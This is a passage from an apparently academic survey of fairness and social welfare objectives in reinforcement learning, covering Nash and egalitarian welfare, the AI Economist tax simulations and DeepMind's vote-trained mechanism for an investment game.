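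Harsanyi objected that this rule lets a trivial loss to the worst-off person outweigh any gain to others. An egalitarian planner, for example, would refuse to move from (4.8, 4.8) to (4.7, 12). Rawls could answer that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and for goods such as income, not for every small allocation. That defence is weaker for an engineer who cites Rawls to justify an egalitarian reward in an employment service.

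Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the product from four axioms:

- if a policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off, it must score higher;
- only the ratios between people's returns under two policies matter when comparing them;
- exchanging two people's names makes no difference;
- between a better and a worse policy there is always a mixture that scores the same as any policy ranked between them.

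If every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms must rank policies as Nash welfare does. The minimum violates the first axiom, because it does not rise when only the better-off person gains. Both the minimum and the generalised Gini function violate the ratio axiom.

Most of the disagreement is about that axiom. Under it, doubling Ben's months of work exactly makes up for halving Ana's, so (2, 6) and (1, 12) must tie. A utilitarian prefers (1, 12) because it gives 13 months of work in total instead of 8, and an egalitarian prefers (2, 6). Neither has a reason to accept the axiom, so Mandal and Gan go too far when they say that any fair objective must satisfy all four. They also prove that the Nash policy gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under the egalitarian policy. That is half for two people but only a thousandth for a thousand job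 seekers, which is hardly any protection.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

These formulas all need numbers for people's well-being, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how little a planner can do with rankings alone. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent social ranking. No such rule can meet all of the following conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must prefer it too. How society ranks two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person may always get their way. (Majority voting fails because it can go in a circle, with each option losing to another.)

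The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the difficulty eases once the planner can make some comparisons between people. Hall and colleagues set out which formula goes with which kind of comparison, given Arrow-like conditions and equal treatment:

| What the planner can compare | Formula it supports |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | The minimum |
| The sizes of one person's own gains, but nothing between people | The product of gains over a benchmark |
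| Gains between people, but not their levels of well-being | The sum |
| Both gains and levels between people | The average, adjusted for inequality |

The minimum belongs in its row of the table only if we also require that moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes things worse. Without that requirement, the planner could equally well maximise the median person's well-being. The product needs a benchmark, such as what each person would have with no service at all, and using one relaxes Arrow's condition that two options be ranked without reference to any others.

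The choice of benchmark can change which policy wins. Mandal and Gan's ratios in effect set it at zero, which makes the middle policy win. If Ben would have found 0.9 months of work without help, his gains are 0.1, 3.1 and 3.9 months under the uneven, middle and equal policies. The products become 1, 18.6 and 18.72, so the equal policy wins. The employment service would have to estimate this benchmark, because it never observes how a client it helped would have done without help.

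Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, extend the case for summing well-being to learned policies. If gains are comparable between people and a few other axioms hold, the reward at each step must rank options by total well-being. The reward can still be any increasing function of that total, and the choice of function matters when rewards are added over time. Suppose one plan produces total well-being of 0 this year and 10 next year, and another produces 4 in both years. Ignoring discounting, a reward equal to the total favours the first plan, by 10 to 8. A reward equal to its square root favours the second, by 4 to about 3.2, even though both rewards rank the options at each step in the same order.

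Kulkarni and Neth also reject the rule that a planner should never choose an option when everybody prefers another, because people may all prefer something today that leads to a much worse future for all of them.

A month's wages may matter far more to a single parent in debt than to someone with savings. If the employment service adds up months of work, it assumes that a month is worth the same to everyone, without having compared their well-being. Hall and colleagues recommend that designers state which comparisons they rely on when they report the formula, so that others can at least challenge them.

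### Rights and fair procedure

Hall and colleagues start from axioms under which a ranking of policies can depend only on how well off each person is. If each person is equally well off under two policies, the policies must count as equally good, even if one involved lying to clients or refusing to hear their appeals. Many philosophers think this leaves out something important. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit what anyone may do to a person and are not goods to maximise. If a violation only lowers a policy's score, enough benefits to other people will outweigh it. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that fair procedure also affects whether people accept a decision.

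One reply is to keep the welfare function but restrict the policies it may choose from:

maximise W(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every right k

Here π is the policy, Cₖ is the expected number of violations of right k, and dₖ is the largest number allowed. If dₖ is zero, no number of extra jobs can make up for a violation. For some rights, the designers can go further and remove the action that would violate them, for example by giving the employment service's system no way to stop anyone's benefits.

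This works well for clear prohibitions. If dₖ is above zero, however, the constraint allows some violations, and they may all fall on the same few people. Two rights can also conflict so that no policy satisfies both, and someone still has to rank them. Procedural rights are harder to protect this way. A client's right to hear the reasons for a decision and to appeal to a person depends mostly on how the service organises its offices, so a constraint on the learner's assignments cannot secure it.

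### What non-linear welfare does to learning

Standard reinforcement learning relies on Richard Bellman's principle that the best plan from now on depends only on the present state. This holds when the goal is a sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every possible future, but it fails for the product and the minimum. Under either of those, if Ana has already had five months of work and Ben none, the next job should go to Ben, and if the reverse is true, it should go to Ana.

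Fan and colleagues show how much welfare a system can lose by ignoring what people have already received. In their example, one of n people gets a point at random, and the system then gives a point to everyone except one person it chooses. If it has a record of who got the first point, it leaves that person out, everyone ends with one point, and Nash welfare (here the nth root of the product of everyone's points) is 1. If it has no record, it leaves out the right person only one time in n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. The average is therefore 1/n, or 0.01 for a hundred people.

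The usual remedy is to add everyone's running total to the state, much as the managers could add the first town's treatment to the state for the second. This gives the learner many more situations to learn about. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates each person's future returns separately, adds them to that person's past returns, and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. In two simulated worlds it achieved a higher average Nash welfare than the best fixed weighting of the objectives, but it learned more slowly as the number of objectives grew. It was also less sensitive than a weighted sum to the arbitrary choice of units. When the researchers raised the reward for one resource to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to that resource and neglected another, while the Nash agent gathered much the same mix as before.

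The algorithm's estimates stabilise, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee the best policy for expected Nash welfare, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain hard problems have no fast solution. They start from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people to maximise the product of their utilities. Earlier work had shown that approximating the best division beyond some fixed accuracy is intractable. Fan and colleagues treat each item as a step and each possible recipient as an action, so a fast method for finding near-optimal policies would also be a fast method for dividing the items.

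The result holds even when nothing is random and the learner knows all the rules. However, it applies to the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. It also applies only to fairness after the event. Efficient methods exist for the ex ante version, which maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns, when the environment is known. Engineers therefore have a computational reason to prefer the ex ante version, but the employment service would still need to justify that choice ethically.

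The ex ante version also has drawbacks if the environment is unknown. Mandal and Gan show that the total shortfall during learning can grow exponentially with the number of people when the objective is the product of their returns, but not when it is the minimum or a generalised Gini function. This growth is less serious than it sounds because they measure the shortfall in units of the product, and a product of n people's returns itself grows exponentially with n.

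A planner can also apply the right formula to a forecast and still treat people badly. In Hall and colleagues' simulation of an electricity network, the controller repeatedly plans several hours ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The egalitarian plan gave one household no grid energy at first and made up for it later, but with repeated replanning the later steps may never happen. In another test, with reduced capacity on a power line, the egalitarian objective put a larger burden on the worst-affected household than the sum did over the hours the controller actually ran. It also raised total cost by 13%, compared with 4% for the Nash objective.

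### Showing decision-makers a few policies

Officials rarely have a view about the right value of p, so Kim and colleagues propose a method that does not require one. Their algorithm computes a small *portfolio* of policies. For every p of 1 or less, at least one of these policies scores close to the best achievable. Officials then compare what each policy would do for each group and choose a policy on that basis.

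The designer sets a tolerance, for example that some policy in the portfolio must reach at least 90% of the best score for any p. The algorithm starts with a very low p, at which the best policy also does well for the worst-off group. It then repeatedly halves an interval to find a higher p up to which that policy is sure to stay within tolerance. It trains a new policy at that p and repeats the process until it reaches p = 1. The search works because a power mean never falls as p rises, so a policy's score at one value of p is a lower bound on its score at any higher p.

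Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio always covers the whole range and that its size grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest, and α is now the tolerance. With κ at 100 and α at 0.9 the ratio is about 44, and it does not depend on how many people the policy affects. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy for any given p.

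No portfolio in the three experiments had more than ten policies. In a simulated disaster-relief task, which distributed aid among twelve groups of neighbourhoods, a single policy reached 70.6% of the best score at the worst value of p, and a portfolio of four reached 99.8%. Four policies picked at random averaged 60.9%. With data from a maternal health programme in India, two policies were enough for 98.2%. In a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of eight reached only 87% although its tolerance was 90%, probably because training did not find the best policies exactly.

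The algorithm needs many optimisation runs (69 for the seven-policy portfolio in the health example). A version that uses less compute needed only seven runs and still reached 99%. In all three experiments, the algorithm chose from a limited set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so "best" means the best in that set.

A high score for the portfolio can hide large differences between people. For Ana and Ben, the equal policy scores at least 87% of the best for every p, so with a tolerance of 85% it would be a complete portfolio by itself. Officials who saw only that policy would not learn that another gives Ana more than twice as much work and leaves Ben with one month. A stricter tolerance makes this less likely, but the guarantee covers only the welfare score, not what any one person gets.

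The portfolio also does not settle the earlier questions of who counts as a group, whether the groups' rewards are on comparable scales, and whether to judge fairness before or after outcomes are known. The experiments measured how well the portfolios covered the range of p, but did not test whether officials make better decisions when given one.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, similarly train a single network for the generalised Gini function that can produce a fair policy for whatever weights a user supplies. This method suits a service that can run a different policy for each user. But the employment service has one set of course places, so Ana and Ben must share a policy even if they would choose different weights.

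## How a tax planner and its taxpayers adapt to each other

In the previous section, the planner knew how many months Ana and Ben would work under each policy and only had to rank the results. A government that sets taxes doesn't know this in advance, because people change how much they work when the rates change. It may not be able to predict those changes from past data either. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in old data reflect how people behaved under old policies, and may no longer hold when the policy changes. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

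*Two-level learning* tries to avoid the problem by training a planner to set rules while simulated people learn to respond to them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues used it to design income taxes in *The AI Economist* (2020). They reworked the experiments in a second version (2021) and published a third in *Science Advances* (2022).

### An economy of builders and gatherers

The simulated economy is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four agents, or 40 by 40 for ten. Agents move across the grid collecting wood and stone, which they can sell to one another or turn into houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. After training, the less skilled agents mostly gather and sell materials, while the most skilled agent buys them and builds houses, though nobody assigns these jobs.

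Every action also costs effort. An agent's *utility*, the quantity it learns to raise, is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's coins, L is all the labour it has done so far, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The agent's reward at each step is the change in u.

In the 2021 version, η is 0.23 and building a house takes 2.1 units of labour. An agent with 1,000 coins gains about 0.2 units of utility from one more coin, so a house that pays 20 coins is worth about 4.1 units before tax. If the tax rate on those coins is 70%, the agent pays 14 coins and gets 3.5 back, because the government shares all revenue equally among the four agents. The agent keeps 9.5 coins, worth about 1.9 units. That is less than the 2.1 units of labour, so the agent does better to stop building.

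Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. A marginal rate applies only to the part of an income within its bracket. Rates range from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The brackets copy the US federal ones for 2018, with one coin standing for $1,000, and the same schedule applies to every agent. The planner sees incomes, coins and market prices but not skill, much as a tax office knows what people earn but not what they could earn.

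The planner's reward at step t is the change in social welfare W:

rₜ = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total rise in welfare over the ten years, by the same cancellation that makes potential-based bonuses harmless. But in 2022 Zheng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 per step for its practical benefits in training. With 100 steps in a year, this amounts to discounting by 18% a year, a rate few finance ministries would defend for valuing the future. A gain at the end of the tenth year then counts for about an eighth to a seventh of the same gain at the start.

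### Two definitions of welfare

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two social welfare functions. One is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. They call it utilitarian, although utilitarians usually weight everyone equally. If an extra coin were worth the same however many an agent had, and work caused no disutility, weighting by the inverse of each agent's coins would give the harmonic mean of their coins, which is the power mean with p = −1.

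The other function multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is a rescaled version of the Gini index, equal to 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. With four agents, whose coins from poorest to richest are x₍₁₎ to x₍₄₎, the product simplifies to

2x₍₁₎ + (4/3)x₍₂₎ + (2/3)x₍₃₎ + 0 × x₍₄₎

The planner's objective is a generalised Gini function, apart from the scale of its weights. Giving the richest agent an extra coin leaves the objective unchanged, because the rise in productivity exactly cancels the fall in equality. No weight is negative, so making an agent poorer never raises the objective, as it could if the planner were trained on the Gini index alone.

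The product of equality and productivity also leaves out effort. If an agent works twice as hard for a few more coins, the product can rise even though the agent is worse off. The weighted average of utilities would include that loss, because it subtracts labour.

### Training both sides at once

The planner's tax rates affect what agents gain from building, and the agents' behaviour affects how much welfare a given set of rates produces. Each side's problem therefore keeps changing as the other adapts. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that if both learn at similar speeds, the rules will always suit the players' past behaviour rather than their present one.

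Early in training, both sides also act largely at random. Every move requires labour, even from an agent that has not yet learned to earn much, and a random tax may take most of the little it earns. Because doing nothing requires no labour, the agent can easily learn to stay idle. The planner then has hardly any income to tax, so it can learn very little about which tax schedules are good.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the difficulties one at a time:

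- The agents first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of labour rose gradually to its full level.
- Taxes then began with a low cap on the marginal rate (10% in the 2021 settings), which rose gradually to 100%. The planner still chose rates almost at random, so the agents got practice under many different schedules.
- The planner began to optimise in earnest about 30 million steps into the taxed phase. Both sides then continued learning together until that phase reached a billion steps.

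To keep the planner's choices random at first, the researchers gave it a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable those choices are, and slowly reduced the bonus. When they reduced it too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Even with these precautions, its reward swung up and down during early training.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe another approach, which nests one learning process inside another. A fresh group of simulated players adapts quickly to the current rules, and the planner changes the rules slowly, after seeing many such groups. This keeps the planner from reacting to the behaviour of half-trained players, but it presumably needs much more computing.

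Joint training is not guaranteed to end at the best tax schedule. The main reassurance is that repeated runs produced similar schedules. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.15 between schedules learned in the same economy with the same objective, compared with 0.57 between those learned in different settings. However, all the runs went through the same training stages, so they could have converged on a schedule that was decent but not the best.

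### The Saez formula

To judge the planner, the researchers compared it with no taxes, with the 2018 US federal rates, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula comes from asking what happens if a government slightly raises the marginal rate on incomes around some level z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more, which the government can hand out again. But people who earn about z now keep less of their next coin, so they work less and the government loses some tax. At the best rate, the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

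τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

Here τ (tau) is the marginal rate at income z. G is how much the planner values an extra coin for people above z, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number a is larger when many people earn about z and few earn more, so the rate discourages many people relative to the number it collects from. The *elasticity* of income, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

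If G is 0.25 and a is 1.5, the best rate is 56% when the elasticity is 0.4, about 37% when it is 0.87, and 14% when it is 3. So a government that uses the formula has to know the elasticity fairly well, but economists find it hard to estimate.

Saez's argument applies to an economy in which each person makes one decision and nobody's decision affects anyone else. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in such an economy, with 100 workers who choose how many hours to work. The disutility of work rises with hours to the power 3.5, which gives every worker an elasticity of 0.4. The learned tax schedule closely matched the one from Saez's formula, with no significant difference in welfare. This is good evidence that two-level learning can find the right answer in cases where theory already provides it.

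### How much the planner gained

The economy of builders and gatherers violates the assumptions of Saez's formula because its agents trade with one another and plan across ten years. The learned taxes did better than the formula in this economy.

| Version | Measure of welfare | Gain over Saez, 4 agents | Gain over Saez, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Equality times productivity | 16% | – |
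| 2021 and 2022 | Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |
| 2021 and 2022 | Utility weighted by inverse income | over 8% | 2% |

The gain on equality times productivity was probably smaller in the later versions partly because the tax formula used for comparison was better tuned. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated the formula's elasticity from recent incomes and tax rates. In 2021 and 2022, they tried a range of values and used whichever worked best, an advantage no real government has. They also changed other things, including the length of training, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

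The US federal tax schedule often scored higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents, so the learned taxes' gain over the formula may overstate their gain over the best existing schedule. In one of the six simulated worlds, the learned taxes were not significantly better than the US schedule on that measure.

The 2022 version describes a tax schedule for the four-agent economy with the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the neighbouring brackets, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. Under this schedule, equality was at least 9% higher than under the alternatives, and the most skilled agent transferred 46% more wealth to the others. The pattern at the top differs in the 2020 version, where the rate on income above 510 coins was higher than under either the formula or the US schedule.

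The two definitions of welfare led to similar tax schedules with four agents but different ones with ten, where rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. One possible reason is that lower taxes encourage work, and that objective doesn't count the effort of working. Zheng and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and write that the economies are too complex for the schedules to be explained intuitively. The lack of an intuitive explanation would be a serious drawback in a real tax system, where a finance minister has to justify tax rates to the public.

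Tacchetti and colleagues criticise the learned tax rates more harshly in their 2025 review. They describe the rates as above 50% at every level of income and as high as 80% on low incomes, a regressive policy that they doubt voters would accept. This does not match the 2022 article, whose main four-agent schedule has low rates in several brackets and is described there as neither progressive nor regressive. David Parkes, an economist and computer scientist, co-wrote both. The review's figures may refer to another of the simulated economies, possibly the one with 100 workers, because an elasticity of 0.4 can justify very high rates.

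A tax schedule with falling marginal rates can still help the poor, because the government returns the revenue in equal shares. Suppose two people earn 20 and 200 coins, and the rate is 80% on the first 40 coins and 50% above that. They pay 16 and 112 coins, and each gets 64 back, so they end up with 68 and 152. The poorer person now has more than three times their original income. But they would keep only a fifth of the next coin they earned (or three-fifths, counting their half of the extra revenue), which weakens their incentive to work more. The 80% rate would probably also be harder to defend in an election than the final incomes.

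### Shifting income between years

The most skilled agents learned to lower their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. They could not hide income, so this was tax avoidance rather than evasion. Nobody programmed this strategy, which follows from the shape of the tax schedule.

A builder who earns 300 coins over two years can sometimes pay less tax by bunching the income into one year. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% above that, earning 150 coins in each year costs 60 coins a year in tax, or 120 in all. Earning 250 in one year and 50 in the next costs 80 and 25, or 105 in all. Bunching saves the builder 15 coins because more of the income is taxed at the lower rate.

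If the rates are swapped, the builder pays 20% on the first 100 coins and 50% above that. Tax on steady earnings is then 45 coins a year, or 90 over two years. Tax on the uneven pattern is 95 coins in one year and 10 in the other, or 105 in total, so bunching income costs the builder 15 coins. The US federal schedule also has rising rates, which explains why Zheng and colleagues did not see income shifting under it. They did see it in 2020 under both the Saez schedule and the learned one, where rates fall at some points as income rises.

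The planner did not stop taxpayers from shifting income. It lost more revenue as shifting increased, but it still collected more than any of the alternatives. Its reward includes the effect of avoidance on total welfare, so it will choose a schedule that allows some avoidance if that schedule scores higher than one that allows none. Many taxpayers would object that high earners can shift income and gatherers mostly cannot, but neither objective accounts for this difference beyond its effect on coins and effort.

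### Why the estimated elasticity did not work best

Zheng and colleagues also estimated the elasticity in the four-agent economy by a standard method. They trained agents under a range of flat taxes, recorded total income at each rate and fitted a line to the results, which gave an elasticity of about 0.87. But when they put different elasticity values into the Saez formula and retrained the agents under each resulting set of taxes, welfare was highest with a value of about 3.

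They attribute the gap mainly to trade. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the only agent who earns that much buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, so the two least skilled agents lose income even though they earn far below that bracket. The Saez formula doesn't account for this loss. Using a higher elasticity in the formula lowers the rates, which happens to offset some of the loss.

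Trade can't easily explain the whole gap, though. The estimate of 0.87 came from total income, so it already includes any fall in the gatherers' earnings under a flat tax. It doesn't include income shifting, because nobody gains by shifting income when the rate is the same in every bracket and every year. Under the formula's bracketed rates, agents can also respond by shifting income, which makes a year's income more sensitive to the tax. The value of 3 is therefore best read as the setting that makes a simple formula perform well in this economy, not as a better measurement of how much taxes reduce work. A government that took it as a measurement would set its rates far too low in an economy where Saez's assumptions held.

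### Real people under a learned schedule

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people. They recruited US participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and put them in groups of four to play a five-minute version of the game. Each participant played under four tax systems in random order. Participants earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, more than half of which depended on how well they played.

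The researchers had to change the game considerably for human players. They removed trading, because they could not design an interface that people found usable, and made building the only action that required labour. People produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They also tested one fixed tax schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" after its shape, whereas the planner in the simulation could change its rates every year.

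The planner was trained to raise equality times productivity. In games with people, its Camelback schedule beat having no taxes on that measure and roughly matched the Saez and US schedules. Its clearest success came in a second batch of games, where it beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin on utility weighted by inverse income, a measure the planner had not been trained to raise.

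Two features of the test weaken this evidence. The test had no trading, so it could not show whether the planner had allowed for the effects of high earners' taxes on everyone else, which is its main claimed advantage over the formula. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or players who were not taking part. This is understandable, but taxes affect how much people produce, so the exclusion could hide games in which a tax schedule led players to give up.

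Some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The trained agents had learned not to waste effort on this, partly because they could profit from trading with their neighbours. A planner trained only with such agents has therefore not been trained to handle spiteful behaviour. The 2021 and 2022 versions report only simulations.

### From simulated taxpayers to real ones

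Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to every policy the planner tries. This is true inside the simulation, but the researchers chose the agents' skills, the effort their work required and their taste for money, and tuned these until incomes under US taxes roughly matched the 2018 US income distribution. Many different combinations of these settings could probably produce the same distribution but lead agents to respond differently to a new tax. Tacchetti and colleagues point out more generally that such results are only as good as the model and its fit to the data.

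Zheng and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume taxpayers are rational, because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. That seems fair for a company owner with an accountant. Tacchetti and colleagues reply that people tend to rely on rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and react to how a choice is presented. An employee who never looks up their marginal tax rate may not respond at all when it changes, so the best tax rate for them could be much higher than for a simulated builder.

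The planner sets seven rates for only four taxpayers, and only the most skilled agent earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. The rate for that bracket is therefore close to a personal tax on one agent. In a country of millions, the planner could not tailor its rates so finely, because each bracket would contain people with very different skills and opportunities. The gains over Saez were smaller with ten agents than with four, but the map was also larger, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

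The learned schedules also depended heavily on the details of each economy. In one layout, water separates a region with wood and stone from a region with only stone. When the planner maximised equality times productivity and the two most skilled agents lived in the richer region, it taxed incomes below 84 coins more heavily than incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When they lived in the poorer region, it taxed the higher incomes more heavily. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts well. It is also a reason for caution, because any real economy differs from all of these simulations far more than they differ from one another.

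Later work has moved closer to real data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the AI Economist to the Covid-19 pandemic, where lockdowns slow the disease but put people out of work. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the simulation reproduced some real patterns, such as restrictions that began strict and then eased, and the planner found a policy predicted to limit deaths without excessive job losses. Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse its policies for real use.

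*TaxAgent* (2025) replaces the specially trained planner with a large language model. In its simulation, this planner achieved the best social outcome of the four tax systems tested, including the Saez formula, and raised equality without much loss of productivity. The language model was presumably trained on a good deal of writing about taxation, whereas the AI Economist started with no knowledge of economics, so the two results support different claims. Mi and colleagues go further by fitting the households in their model economy to real data, but the model predicts working hours less well, which matters for the elasticity.

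Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Tacchetti and colleagues report that any government has based a tax on these methods. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues described their results as a first step, "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A finance ministry could still, more modestly, use simulated taxpayers to look for loopholes in a tax schedule drafted by its officials. The agents discovered income shifting without any hint that it was possible, and officials could check a suspected loophole against tax records before changing anyone's rates.

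## Learning the goal from votes and ratings

Zheng and colleagues wrote the tax planner's welfare functions themselves, without input from the people who played under its taxes. A designer can instead ask the people affected what they prefer and reward the learner for giving them that. Researchers have tried this with votes in a small economic game, and AI companies do something similar with people's ratings of chatbot answers. Neither group has to write down a welfare function, but both still need a procedure to turn many people's choices into one reward, and that procedure serves as a welfare function.

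### A game with one rich player

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a planner to win votes from people playing an online investment game (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Each game has four players and ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four. The more coins players end up with, the more real money they earn.

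The researchers compared the planner with three rules devised by people. The *strict egalitarian* rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins, so that the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

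| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three rules have a weakness. Under equal shares, a contributed coin grows to 1.6 coins but its contributor gets back only 0.4, so each player earns more by keeping it. When people played under this rule, contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if all four players contributed everything, the rich player would put in 10 coins and get back 6.4. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but rich players' contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less.

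### Training on predicted votes

Training a planner takes far more games than people can play, so the researchers built virtual players. They trained neural networks to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, given the game so far, using roughly 4,000 records of people playing pilot games.

The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their *relative payout*, which is what they received from the fund divided by the coins they had been given. A virtual player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

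P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

where a and b are that player's relative payouts under the two rules, added up over the ten rounds. The planner's reward was the sum of these probabilities over the four players. It learned by a policy-gradient method, in simulated elections against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among a whole family of rules.

So the planner's reward was a proxy for votes, not the votes themselves, and the formula gives more weight to each coin paid to a poorer player. For someone who gets 2 coins a round, two extra coins from the fund over the whole game raise the predicted chance of a vote from 50% to 80%. The rich player needs ten extra coins for the same rise. The formula also ignores the coins that players keep, so someone who did well by contributing little looks like a dissatisfied voter.

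### The learned rule and the elections

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner's rule pays people according to what they contribute relative to their means. But it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. The vote formula measures payouts relative to means, which probably explains part of the resemblance. Nobody built in the penalty for low contributions. Koster and colleagues take it as a sign that people prefer rules that punish free riders, although we can't tell from the votes whether people liked the punishment itself or only the larger fund it produced.

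New participants then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule, an existing idea from philosophy, depended on how equal the players' starting positions were. The learned rule took 64.5% of the vote when everyone received 10 coins, 54.5% under moderate inequality and 47.4% under the greatest inequality, which is not statistically different from a tie.

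The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They left a rich player with a low payout less readily than the planner did, and they gave poorer players too little for generous contributions. They could remember earlier rounds, while the planner had only the current round as input, but the planner was trained on about five million simulated games. The comparison covered only one level of inequality, with 10 coins for the rich player and 4 for the others. Koster and colleagues add that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known which referee was human.

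### The same goal with a different model of people

The comparison with rational players is the most informative for setting a social goal. Koster and colleagues replaced the virtual players with agents that learned to maximise their own earnings, but otherwise trained the planner in the same way. When players had unequal means, the resulting planner neglected the rich player and paid mainly the other three.

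When people played under this rule, the rich player quickly stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost money too, even though the rule looks like a sensible way to win three votes out of four. In the election, 57.2% preferred the planner trained on imitations of people. When the players had equal means, the two planners did about equally well.

Both planners had the goal of winning votes. One did worse because its designers had made wrong assumptions about how people would respond, and changing the reward would not have fixed that. The tax planner of Zheng and colleagues could have the same fault, because it was trained entirely with agents that maximise their own utility. Imitating people is also an imperfect solution, because the virtual players had copied people who lived under other rules, and their reactions to new rules had to be extrapolated.

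### Starting from random rules

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need data on people's behaviour under that rule to build the model. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tackled this by collecting the data in stages.

The researchers began with a planner that divided the fund at random. Groups of four played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. Both games used the same rule and differed only in how people happened to play, but the votes still showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers trained virtual players on this data, trained the planner to win votes against copies of itself, and then recruited new people to play under the improved rule. They stopped after seven rounds of data collection, when further training brought almost no more simulated votes.

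People's behaviour shifted over time. Virtual players trained on early data predicted later groups less well, and the error grew with each change of rule. The planner still learned much the same policy as Koster's, in which contributions below a threshold earned very little. It used about a quarter of the data (1,242 games instead of 4,809), and the researchers never had to supply a good rule for it to compete against.

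It won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as the earlier planner, but with fewer voters the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tacchetti and colleagues later wrote that the method produced a rule more popular than strong rules devised by people, a stronger claim than this result supports.

The method also requires people to live under bad rules while the planner learns. In a half-hour game this costs them a little money, but an employment service could not assign courses at random for months to see how clients react. Balaguer and colleagues say the method suits only settings where such exploration is safe, and suggest limiting the possible rules beforehand, for example by starting with a policy trained in simulation.

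### Objections to majority voting

A majority can vote to neglect a minority. Koster and colleagues point out that in their game, as in most societies, the minority was the better-off group, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. The rich player in the game also had protection that didn't depend on votes, because everyone else lost money when that player stopped contributing. The long-term unemployed can't impose a similar loss on the other clients of an employment service. If three-quarters of the clients had lost their jobs recently, a planner could win every election while giving all the courses to that group.

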